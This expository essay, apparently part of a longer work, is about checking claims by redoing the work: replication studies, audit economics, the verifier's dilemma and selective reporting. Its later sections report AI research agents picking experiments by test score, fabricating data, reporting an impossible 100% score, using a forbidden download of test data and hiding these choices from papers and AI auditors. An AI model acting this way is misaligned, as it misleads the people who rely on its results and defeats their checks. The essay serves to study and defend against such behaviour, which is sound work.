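For example, suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.25 in 206 observations and its replication found 0.10 in 545, which are the median figures. This table applies five of the measures to that pair. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit a study's data. A prediction interval is wider because it also allows for chance variation in the replication.

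| Test of success | Result for this pair | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The new effect is significant and in the original direction | Pass | 49.3% |
| The original effect lies in the replication's confidence interval | Fail: 0.25 is outside 0.02 to 0.18 | 28.6% |
| The new effect lies in the original's confidence interval | Fail: 0.10 is outside 0.12 to 0.37 | 38.6% |
| The new effect lies in the prediction interval | Pass: 0.10 is inside 0.09 to 0.39 | 51.2% |
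| The two studies combined give a significant effect | Pass: the combined correlation is 0.14 | 74.8% |

The measures can give different results because they test different things. The significance test checks only for an effect in the claimed direction, so a replication that finds a correlation of 0.10 can confirm an original claim of 0.25. The interval tests compare the sizes of the effects, so a replication can fail them by finding a much stronger effect than the original did.

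Sample size also affects the measures differently. A larger replication has a narrower confidence interval, so the original effect is more likely to fall outside it, even though the evidence for some effect is stronger. A small original study has such a wide prediction interval that it is hard to contradict. If it reports a correlation of 0.40 in 25 people, which is just significant, a replication with 545 people could find a correlation of exactly zero and still fall within the prediction interval.

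Combining the studies gives the highest success rate because the original results, which were all positive, count towards the total. This is a poor test for a checker who suspects fraud, because it includes the suspect data. Suppose a worker invents a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people, and the checker finds 0.02 in 545, which is indistinguishable from zero. The combined correlation is 0.08, which is still significant, so the faked claim passes.

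Some of the spread arises because not every measure suits every statistical method, and one measure could be applied to only 108 of the 164 papers. The replication teams' own verdicts almost always followed the significance test. A checker would do better to report the new effect with its confidence interval, and to decide in advance how small an effect would still support the claim.

### Was it really the same experiment?

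A worker whose claim fails to replicate can always reply that the checker did something differently. The reply may be right, since no two experiments are identical. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what about Obama mattered for the original claim.

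The SCORE results are weak evidence that such differences sometimes matter. In 16 papers' worth of replications, the effect was significant in the opposite direction. If half of the 164 papers had claimed effects that don't exist, chance alone would have produced about two such reversals. Some effects may really reverse in a different setting, but errors in either study could also explain the reversals.

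A failed replication is weaker evidence against an effect when the replication may have differed from the original experiment in an important way. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the checker left out something essential, so that even a real effect would almost never appear. Power of 90% then effectively becomes 72%, and a failure lowers a 50% probability that the effect is real to 22% instead of 9%.

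Checkers can reduce this problem by asking critics to review the design before anyone knows the result. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated laboratory experiments from prominent cancer papers, did this through the journal *eLife*. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a replication that tested drugs on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The team couldn't get all the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers raised no concerns at that stage, but after the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells were the reason. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although it was the same as in the original.

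The cells may still have been the reason, because reviewers can overlook something important and notice it later. The explanation is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it by running the experiment with both kinds of cells.

Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, ran a test of this kind in psychology. An earlier project had tried to repeat 100 studies, and in 11 cases the original authors had objected to the replication's design before data collection began. Only one of those 11 replicated, and critics of the project blamed the failures on the unresolved objections.

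Ebersole and colleagues took ten of the 11 studies and revised the designs, which experts then reviewed. Several laboratories ran each study, some with the disputed design, some with the revised one and some with both. The typical study had six or seven laboratories and about 1,280 participants in total. If the design flaws had caused the failures, the revised versions should have produced effects closer to the original ones. These were the median correlations:

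| Version | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| Disputed designs, repeated at several laboratories | 0.04 |
| Revised designs, at several laboratories | 0.05 |

The revisions made almost no difference. Using several laboratories also makes it unlikely that one careless team caused the result, and large samples make it unlikely that the studies missed an effect of the original size.

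This is good evidence against the objection for these ten studies, which critics had picked out as among the most likely to have suffered from bad design. It can't settle the matter in general. Ten psychology studies show little about cancer cells, and laboratories that use the same design repeat its mistakes, as programmers do when they work from the same specification. Researchers can only vary factors that somebody has thought of, and they can't vary some of those at all. If an effect depended on how students felt about politics in 2008, for example, no revised design will reproduce it.

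Each condition that defenders add to the original claim makes it narrower. "Reminders raise attendance" is more useful to a hospital than "reminders raised attendance in one clinic in 2019". If the worker made the broad claim, a failed replication in an ordinary clinic counts against that claim, even if the narrow one is true.

### 193 cancer experiments

To repeat an experiment, the checker needs to know exactly what the worker did. The Cancer Biology project shows how hard it can be to find this out. Its organisers chose 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012.

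| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Chosen for replication | 193 |
| Described well enough to repeat without asking the authors | 0 |
| Plan accepted after peer review | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The missing details were often basic. In one of the worst cases, according to Errington and colleagues, the paper left out how many cancer cells the researchers injected into the mice, how they injected them, and on which days they took measurements. The checkers also needed the size and variability of the original effects to decide how many animals to use. Only four experiments had any of their underlying data publicly available. Even after writing to the authors, the checkers got no data for 68% of the experiments.

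Some authors worked hard to help. One group supplied its raw data, its tumour cells, a detailed protocol and the stock numbers of the mice. But for 32% of the experiments, the authors didn't reply or gave no useful help. In one case the authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the legal paperwork was still unfinished after more than a year, so the checkers made their own.

Full instructions weren't always enough to repeat an experiment. Of the 76 experiments the laboratories started, only 25 went ahead without changes to the plan. One was meant to test whether killing certain blood-vessel cells shrinks brain tumours in mice. The team repeating it first needed cancer cells of which at least 80% carried an added gene. They tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and gave up as the costs rose.

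The checkers never got as far as testing the claim about tumours, so that experiment neither confirmed nor refuted it. The result raises some doubt about whether the original cells behaved as described, but the checkers may have missed a step that nobody wrote down.

*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers the 11 papers for which the checkers had an approved plan but couldn't complete it. Four of the replication attempts produced no experimental results, and two produced only incomplete ones. In the other five, the checkers finished some of the experiments.

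A replication took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years, from choosing the paper to publishing the result. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, and almost a year passed before the checkers had an approved plan. Each experiment ended up costing about $53,000. According to Grens, in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*, the project originally expected to spend $25,000 to $35,000 on each study, and it cut its target from 50 papers to 37 as the estimate rose to about $40,000. It finished experiments from 23 papers.

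*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of the 50 completed experiments, which measured 158 effects. For 97 positive effects, the original paper gave enough numbers for a full comparison. When repeated, 43% of these were significant in the original direction, compared with about 87% expected if the replications had agreed with the originals. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the originals. As in SCORE, the success rate depended heavily on the measure, from 18% when the original effect had to lie in the replication's confidence interval to 62% when the checkers combined the two studies.

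Repeating the work also let the checkers improve the methods. None of the 15 original animal experiments reported blinding (keeping staff from knowing which animals received the treatment), and only one reported assigning animals to treatments at random. The replications reported blinding in five of the experiments and random assignment in 13.

If missing know-how had caused most of the failures, experiments should have replicated more often when the original authors shared materials or explained their methods well. Errington and colleagues found no consistent link with either, though 23 papers are too few to rule one out.

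The 143 unfinished experiments may have been more reliable than the rest or less. Some of them stopped because of money or paperwork, which have little to do with whether a claim is true. But poor documentation can also leave a false claim unchallenged, because a checker who can't work out how to run an experiment can't show that it fails. Researchers can make that problem much less likely by publishing the full protocol and depositing cells and plasmids in a public collection soon after doing the work.

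## When is redoing the work affordable?

A checker can rebuild many programs in a few minutes, whereas replicating a cancer paper took nearly four years on average. The difference depends partly on the size of the original job and partly on how much of it the checker has to redo.

A repeat usually costs less than the original because the worker already knows what to do. If the leaf-sorting agent trained forty models before choosing one, and each took 100 hours on a chip that rents for $1.60 an hour, the project cost $6,400. Retraining the chosen model costs $160.

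Large AI companies also spend most of their computing budgets on searching for a recipe that works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and other development work. Someone who knew the recipe could therefore repeat the final runs for about a tenth of the total, but would have to accept OpenAI's synthetic data or pay to generate it again.

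Redoing steps in parallel saves time, though not necessarily money. Several checkers can redo different parts of a training run at once if the worker saved checkpoints. But a study that follows patients for ten years takes another ten years to redo, and hiring more doctors doesn't shorten it.

Redoing the work also costs much more if the original materials are gone. Re-running a regression takes minutes with the original data, but collecting the data again may cost as much as the first study did. Some events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, can't be repeated to test an explanation of them.

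| Work | Main cost of the original | What a repeat takes |
|---|---|---|
| Software build | Months or years of programming | Minutes or hours of computing |
| Model reply | Generating the text token by token | One faster pass over the finished text |
| Regression | Collecting data and choosing the analysis | Minutes of computing, if the data survive |
| Large training run | Experiments to find the recipe | The whole final run, or a sample of its steps |
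| Ten-year clinical trial | Treating and following patients | Nearly the full cost and another ten years |
| Single historical event | Finding and interpreting sources | Impossible, though a checker can reread the sources or study similar events |

A clinical trial can also be hard to repeat because doctors may refuse to give half of the new patients a placebo if the first trial showed that the drug saves lives.

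### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if

chance that the result is false × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a farm would lose $10,000 by relying on a false score for the leaf model, and retraining the model would expose 80% of false scores. If there is a 5% chance that the score is false, retraining saves $400 on average and costs $160. If the chance is only 1%, retraining saves $80 on average and isn't worth doing.

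A cheaper check may be worth making first. Re-scoring the saved model might cost $1 and catch 30% of false scores, saving $150 on average. Retraining would still be worthwhile if it caught all of those and another 50% of false scores, because it would save another $250 on average, or $160 after its cost.

*How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, applies similar reasoning to biomedical papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). IFP puts the cost of an average paper at $300,000 and of repeating one at $75,000. The benefit is the money that other researchers would otherwise waste building on a false result. IFP assumes that a failed replication eventually reduces a paper's citations by about 35%, and that only a small share of those citations reflect a real influence on later work.

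These are its estimates for papers that are three years old. The average saving is the return multiplied by $75,000.

| Citations expected over 15 years | Chance that a replication overturns the paper | Average saving | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | $12,000 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 20% | $102,000 | 1.36 |
| 600 | 33% | $583,000 | 7.77 |

A return below 1 means the money would do more good in new research. Delay lowers the return, because a replication can't save money that other laboratories have already spent. For the paper with 200 citations, waiting until six years after publication cuts the return from 1.36 to 0.71. IFP estimates that about 10% of NIH-funded papers are worth repeating. Repeating only the most promising 7% would cost $675 million a year, or about 1.4% of the NIH's budget.

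IFP's estimated returns may be too high. Each experiment in the Cancer Biology project cost about $53,000, and the project completed about two experiments per paper. IFP treats the $53,000 as the cost of repeating a whole paper and bases its $75,000 on it. Doubling the cost would lower the return from 1.36 to 0.68, so the middle paper would no longer be worth repeating.

But the calculation leaves out harm to patients. IFP itself mentions the DECREASE trials, fraudulent studies that made a harmful pre-surgery treatment look beneficial and may have led to tens of thousands of deaths. Even a very expensive replication of those trials would have been worth its cost.

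### Making cheating unprofitable

Checks can also prevent false results by deterring workers from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from cheating

The audit rate is the share of jobs that the checker redoes, and the detection rate is the chance that redoing a false job exposes it. If a worker gains $1,000 by skipping the work and faces a penalty of $50,000, skipping becomes unprofitable on average when the chance of being caught exceeds 2%. With a detection rate of 80%, this requires an audit rate just over 2.5%. If each repeat costs $400, auditing adds an average of about $10 per job.

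High penalties cost honest workers money when re-runs don't reliably match honest work. If one honest job in a hundred doesn't match its re-run and the checker punishes every mismatch without investigating, an honest worker in this example loses an average of $12.50 per job.

The penalty must also be enforceable. An anonymous worker online can disappear, and a small company can go bankrupt. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) requires workers to deposit a bond, which they lose if someone proves their result false. It assumes that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a reasonable cost. Workers can only deposit what they can afford. If the worker in the earlier example deposited $5,000 instead of $50,000, the chance of catching them would have to exceed 20%.

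An AI agent has no savings or career to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but this deters the agent only if it anticipates the consequence and acts to avoid it, and a checker can't count on either. Fining the company that runs the agent is more promising, because the company can test the agent more carefully or switch to a different model. But fines don't guarantee that the agent will behave better, so for important work the checker should rely on catching errors rather than deterring them.

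Copies of the same AI model tend to behave alike, so a faked result from one copy is a reason to re-examine other jobs the model has done. Catching one fake can therefore be worth much more than the loss avoided on that job.

### Checkers who stop checking

If penalties work and almost nobody cheats, checkers rarely find anything. They may then decide that checking is a waste of money, which makes cheating profitable again. This is the verifier's dilemma. Truebit, a company whose founder co-wrote the work, traces it to a 2015 paper on blockchains by Luu, Teutsch and colleagues. (A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers are supposed to check.)

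*opML* (2024), a proposal for checking AI outputs on blockchains, works out when a self-interested checker gives up. It happens when the probability of cheating is below

cost of a check ÷ (reward for catching a cheat + checker's loss if the cheat succeeds)

If a check costs $10, the reward is $400 and the loss is $100, checking breaks even at a cheating rate of 2%. At a rate of 1%, each $10 check brings in only $5 on average. But if nobody checks, every worker has a reason to cheat. In the only equilibrium, workers sometimes cheat and checkers sometimes check.

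A client who bears the losses can avoid this by committing to a fixed audit rate and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. The money isn't wasted, because the audits are the reason there is little to find. The problem is harder to avoid when the client hires other people to check. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which applies the dilemma to training runs, points out that a checker can report "Success" without doing the work.

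Paying checkers only for the errors they find doesn't solve the problem, because they earn nothing when there are no errors to find. As the forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* puts it, "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) therefore combines a fee for the work with a large prize for finding an error and a penalty for false alarms.

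Even then, setting the fee is difficult. In one of the paper's examples, a checker tests a table of numbers and gets a fee that covers the search if 10% of the entries are wrong, plus a prize of 50 times the fee. At that error rate, the checker finds a mistake after about ten entries. If only one entry in a thousand is wrong, the search takes about a hundred times as long as the fee covers, and the prize doesn't cover the extra work. The paper concludes that a checker can more safely accept a contract that pays for repeating the whole job.

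The client can plant errors to make sure that paid checkers do the work. This applies the deterrence rule to the checkers. Suppose the client secretly puts a false result into 2% of the jobs. A checker saves $10 by skipping a check, so any fine above $500 for missing a planted error makes skipping unprofitable. The client can also use planted errors to measure the detection rate. If a checker finds 45 out of 50, the rate is about 90%, provided that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A checker who learns to recognise planted errors can pass without looking for real ones.

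### What journals pay

*Lessons from a Decade of Replications* (Eubank, 2016) describes checks at the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, where a graduate student ran the authors' code and compared the output with the paper. Each check took about six hours and cost roughly $180. In 14 of 24 papers, some results differed from the output of the authors' own code, so the journal paid about $310 for each paper with a discrepancy. Some discrepancies were rounding errors, but others were coefficients with the wrong sign or badly wrong sample sizes. Eubank considered it far too expensive to rebuild every analysis from the written description or check all the code line by line.

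At the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS), checking a paper and preparing its files for release took an average of eight hours of staff time. The process added a median of 53 days to publication, according to *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?*, an Inside Higher Ed article by the journal's editor and two colleagues that uses data from 2017. The first report took 20 days. Authors spent much of the remaining time making corrections, and they resubmitted their files 1.7 times on average. The checks had found few major flaws in the research, and their main benefit was that other people could now run the files.

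*Management Science*, a larger journal, relied on volunteers. Its update on the first 600 reviews (*Management Science*, 2023) put the average time at 27 days, of which the authors took 15. The volunteers could test whether the code ran for only 64% of the papers, and they didn't check the results. By 2025, accepted papers were waiting in a growing queue. In an editorial that year, the journal announced that it had brought in cascad, a non-profit certification agency, and would charge $79 for each submission.

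The journal received 4,200 submissions in 2022 and accepted 430 papers. At that volume, the fee would raise at most $332,000, or about $770 per accepted paper, and probably much less because many authors qualify for waivers. The editors decided against charging only for accepted papers because that fee would have been much higher and wouldn't have applied to papers already in the queue.

The American Economic Association (AEA) has used 201 undergraduates to help check roughly 400 articles a year. Each student needs about 20 hours of training. The AEA Data Editor expects the budget to be cut. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) explains that such work is generally hard to fund because everyone benefits from verification, but whoever does it bears the cost.

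Checks take much longer when they also include alternative analyses. The teams in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* did this and spent an average of 13 active days on each report. About 8% of teams spent more than 100 days, usually because they found major errors and had to discuss them repeatedly with the original authors. A journal that budgets only for running the code may therefore run out of money when it finds a serious problem.

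### Cheaper forgeries and cheaper re-runs

AI can produce a convincing log for cents, but it has also made many re-runs much cheaper. The blogger dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, summarises a working paper by Fishman and Sekeres in which an AI agent reproduced an economics paper's main results in 14 minutes. The fastest human reanalysis in their comparison took 40 hours, about 172 times as long. That ratio comes from a single trial, and the human team may have done more than the agent.

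*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to test whether the findings of ten management papers held up under other reasonable analyses. Each assessment cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56. If a finding has a 5% chance of being false and the check would expose half of false findings, spending $56 is worthwhile whenever a false finding would cost more than $2,240. The same check done by a person over 13 eight-hour days at $30 an hour would cost $3,120, so it would be worthwhile only if a false finding would cost more than about $125,000.

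Once re-running a paper takes little labour, missing materials become the main obstacle. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI system to re-run 384 political science papers. The system processed one paper with 25 scripts in less than four minutes, including some extra statistical tests. It fully reproduced 237 papers. Of the other 147, 109 had no files available and 24 depended on restricted data.

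Authors could run their own code on restricted data and prove that they had done so. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2026) proposes using a protected part of a computer chip that produces a signed proof of which code it ran. In a trial on published papers, this cost $1.35 to $1.80 per paper. Li's comparison with the $79 submission fee is misleading because most of a journal's expense is people's time, and authors would still have to prepare the files. Li acknowledges that the proof doesn't show whether the code follows the paper's method, which data editors often can't check either.

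Cheap computation also increases the amount of work to check. AJPS submissions rose by 19% from 2025 to 2026, and Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*, expect AI to push the number higher. A dishonest researcher can also try hundreds of analyses and report only the few that worked. Fishman and Sekeres calculate that, at the new prices, a journal that once relied on 50 supporting analyses would need about 7,000 to keep false findings as rare as before. They want researchers to commit in advance to a full list of reasonable analyses and let a program run them all, rather than have journals ask for 7,000.

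Laboratory work hasn't become cheaper to the same extent. Cells still take time to grow, and patients still have to come back for appointments. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that AI agents can produce plausible findings much faster than anyone can test them experimentally. If laboratories can repeat 200 experiments a year and researchers report 10,000, the audit rate is 2%. If AI helps researchers report 100,000, real or invented, the rate falls to 0.2%. Even if repeating a faked experiment always exposed it, the penalty needed to deter a fraud that gains someone $1,000 would rise from $50,000 to $500,000.

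## What can redoing the work not catch?

When an analysis takes little computing to run, a worker can try many versions and report only the one that came out best. The reported result is real, so a checker who re-runs that version will get the same result and won't learn that the others were tried.

Selective reporting is harder to find than most other faults. A close reader can find a back door like the one in xz or a hard-coded success rate, and someone who reads the specification carefully may notice an error that two programs share. But a worker who reports the best of forty honest runs can hand over correct code, genuine data and an accurate log of that run, none of which shows that the other 39 runs happened.

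### Twenty tests and ten seeds

Suppose that text-message reminders have no effect on attendance, and a worker tests them separately in 20 clinics at the usual 0.05 threshold. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The worker therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one clinic where reminders seem to matter. If one turns up, the worker can write a paper about that clinic alone. A checker with the clinic's data and the code will reproduce the p-value exactly. Someone who knew about all 20 tests would expect about one significant result by chance.

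Seeds offer a similar opportunity. Suppose that the leaf-sorting model scores 90.1% on average over many seeds, that the standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points, and that the scores follow a bell curve. The agent trains the model with ten seeds and reports the highest score. On average, the best of ten draws lies

∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx = 1.54

standard deviations above the mean. Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. (Any of the ten draws can be the highest, and the other nine must lie below it.) The agent can therefore expect to report 90.1 + 1.54 × 0.8 = 91.3%.

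If the checker retrains the model with the recorded seed, the model scores 91.3% again. With five fresh seeds, the average score will be between about 89.4% and 90.8% in 95% of cases, so the checker learns that 91.3% was too high.

Rerunning with fresh seeds corrects the reported figure better than it proves that the agent searched for it. All five fresh scores will fall below the reported one 67% of the time if the agent picked the best of ten runs, but also 17% of the time if it trained the model only once, so this result favors the best-of-ten explanation by a likelihood ratio of only 4.

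*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that choosing the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 across 2,047 public datasets, with some gain in 92% of them. The gain disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows, which suggests that most of it came from luck on small test sets rather than from better models. All the datasets were tables, so the figures may not apply to photographs.

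*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) calls deliberately choosing a favorable random seed "seed hacking", but researchers can do much the same thing by accident. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) points out that someone who keeps adjusting a model by trial and error is also trying out new random outcomes, even if none of the adjustments matters. Competing teams can do this collectively if only the luckiest one publishes. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) found risky uses of seeds, such as relying on a single fixed seed, in more than half of 85 papers on language processing.

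### Outcomes, baselines and stopping points

A clinical trial usually measures many things, and the researchers name one in advance as the primary outcome. If they name blood pressure and it doesn't improve but sleep does, they can write the paper about sleep. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 studies of such changes. In the median study, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials. Some of those changes may have had good reasons, but re-running the published analysis can't reveal that the outcome was changed.

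Re-running an analysis also can't catch a stopping point that was chosen because of the results. A worker can test the data after every batch of patients and stop as soon as the result is significant. With five evenly spaced tests, an effect that doesn't exist will look significant at some point about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test. Every re-run uses the data file that ended at that point, so it produces the same false result.

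In machine learning, the worker can also treat the baseline unfairly. Suppose the agent tries forty versions of its own leaf model and runs a rival model once. Even if all the versions and the rival are equally good, and the scores have the same spread as before, the best of the forty will beat the rival by about 1.7 points on average, with both scores genuine.

Companies can gain from choosing which scores to publish, even when somebody else does the scoring. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of the researchers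 had submitted competing models to the site, but they also showed the effect on the site itself by submitting several versions of their own.

Sometimes the test doesn't measure what the claim is about. If 1,800 of the 2,000 leaf photographs show healthy plants, a program that calls every leaf healthy scores 90%, so a score of 91.3% is weak evidence that the model can detect disease. Another measure could favour a different model. Roth found that changing the measure reversed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets.

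How a worker divides the data can have a similar effect. A model meant to predict next year's plant diseases should be trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. If the worker mixes the years at random, the model learns from the period it is supposed to predict. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, Roth found that random mixing raised the AUC by an average of 0.023.

### One hundred papers and 504 new analyses

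How much a worker can gain by choosing an analysis depends on how much the defensible analyses differ. SCORE tested how much they differ for 100 published claims. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* reports 504 new analyses by 457 researchers, with at least five for each claim. The organisers had dropped papers that failed a re-run. Of the 100 that remained, 91 had passed a re-run, and nobody had tried to re-run the other nine.

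The researchers compared results using Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The conclusions agreed more often:

| Conclusion of the new analysis | Share of the 504 analyses |
|---|---|
| Same as the original | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 2% |

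Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed for 80. If each analyst had a 74% chance of agreeing regardless of the paper, all five would have agreed with the original conclusion for only about 22% of the claims. Some claims are therefore much more robust than others. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from studies that only observed people.

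The median effect fell from 0.43 in the original papers to 0.35 in the new analyses. The original authors may have chosen analyses that gave larger effects, but the new analysts had read the papers and may have wanted to find something different. The study can't separate these explanations or show how many analyses the original authors tried. It does show that an author who wanted a different result could often have reached one with a reasonable-looking analysis.

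Passing one kind of check is also only weak evidence that work will pass another. According to the Center for Open Science, a separate analysis of the SCORE data found that the various measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another.

### One analysis out of a hundred for $1.68

AI agents make this kind of search cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents data on four disputed questions, including whether coffee is good for health and whether immigration reduces support for welfare. They gave each agent a short description of a belief, for or against, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

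Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results at first. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked which analysis to report. On the immigration question, they reached opposite conclusions even after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration and attitudes to welfare were unrelated.

Reviewers who saw a summary of the chosen analysis usually didn't object. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human experts checked 40 reports, and 31 of those (78%) got a pass from most of the experts assigned to them. The reviewers were probably right about the analysis in each report, but they couldn't see the other 99 analyses.

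A worker can also keep the same numbers but change the rule for interpreting them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told Claude Code to search defensible approaches for the result closest to a hypothesis. Its estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 without the instruction. A checker who compared only the estimates would have seen little difference.

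### Two AI scientists under test

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for selective choices in two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't know the answers from training. The systems had to learn hidden rules for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

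In one test, the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose names didn't indicate how difficult they were. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its selections.

Another test used data in which 20% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so a legitimate method should have scored no more than about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. Luo and colleagues found that both systems sometimes used only part of the data or made up new data, and that this was sometimes left out of the finished papers.

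The most direct test of selection used five finished experiments from each project. Researchers are supposed to choose between models using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Both systems therefore chose partly by test score, which inflates the score they report.

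The researchers then asked an AI model to look for four faults, first using only the papers and then using the logs and code as well. Half the projects in each test had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
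| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With logs and code, the AI reviewer caught 67% of the projects that had selected by test score, up from 32%, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had the fault, a flagged project would have only a 22% chance of having it, so somebody would still have to read the log.

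Newer models do better when the records are well organised. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, altered half of the 50 claims in a research report and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the structured record of the project and 0.268 with the report alone. But an altered claim is easier to find than a selective one, because it contradicts something in the record.

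The same team tested auditors on another agent's files, which were less organised. That agent's report had warned that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, but the researchers removed the warning. All three auditors missed the problem because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

In another project, an auditor traced suspiciously convenient predictions to a forbidden download of test data. The agent had saved those predictions, so re-running its later steps would have reproduced the score. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the download and repeated the work from there.

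Unreported runs leave a checker in an awkward position. Only records can show that they happened, and the worker usually keeps the records.

### Letting the checker choose

A checker can choose the seeds, the data or the test so that the worker can't select favorable ones. As with spot checks, the worker should commit to the method first, and an independent source should then supply the seeds, because a hostile checker could keep drawing them until the model does badly.

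Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds won't catch a fault that has nothing to do with the seed. The test set still contains the same photographs, and the comparison still uses the same poorly tuned rival model. New seeds also take a lot of compute for large jobs, since training a model with five of them takes five times as much as repeating the original run once.

Repeating the work on new data tests more of the claim, but the result can be hard to interpret. Roth cites a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Benjamin Recht's team built the new set by following the original procedure, yet every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Roth takes this as evidence that years of reusing the old test set had inflated the scores, but Recht's team concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

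For a statistical analysis, the checker can run many reasonable alternatives on the same data. Miao and colleagues had agents produce 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review, which cost about $100. They then calculated an "m-value" for each result that human researchers had published:

m = 2 × share of the analyses at least as extreme as the published one, in the same direction

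If 44 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as negative as the published one, the m-value would be 0.02. About 5% of results chosen at random from this collection would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the human results, 13.5% did, which is consistent with selective reporting.

A low m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong, because the best method may be one that few analysts use. A hundred copies of one model may also give too narrow a picture of what is reasonable. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude Code agents tested the same hypotheses on share-trading data, and each family of models consistently favoured certain measures. But when Miao and colleagues recomputed their m-values with a model from another company, the two sets agreed on 93% of the results they flagged or cleared.

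### Registering the plan

Researchers can also register their hypotheses and methods publicly before they collect the data. If the clinic worker had registered one clinic and one outcome, the chance of a false result would have been 5% instead of 64%.

A pre-analysis plan has to be detailed enough to rule out alternative analyses. Brodeur and Cook examined 15,992 test statistics from economics trials in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* Registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs of selective analysis, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer of these signs. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) observe in the published version that many registrations have no such plan.

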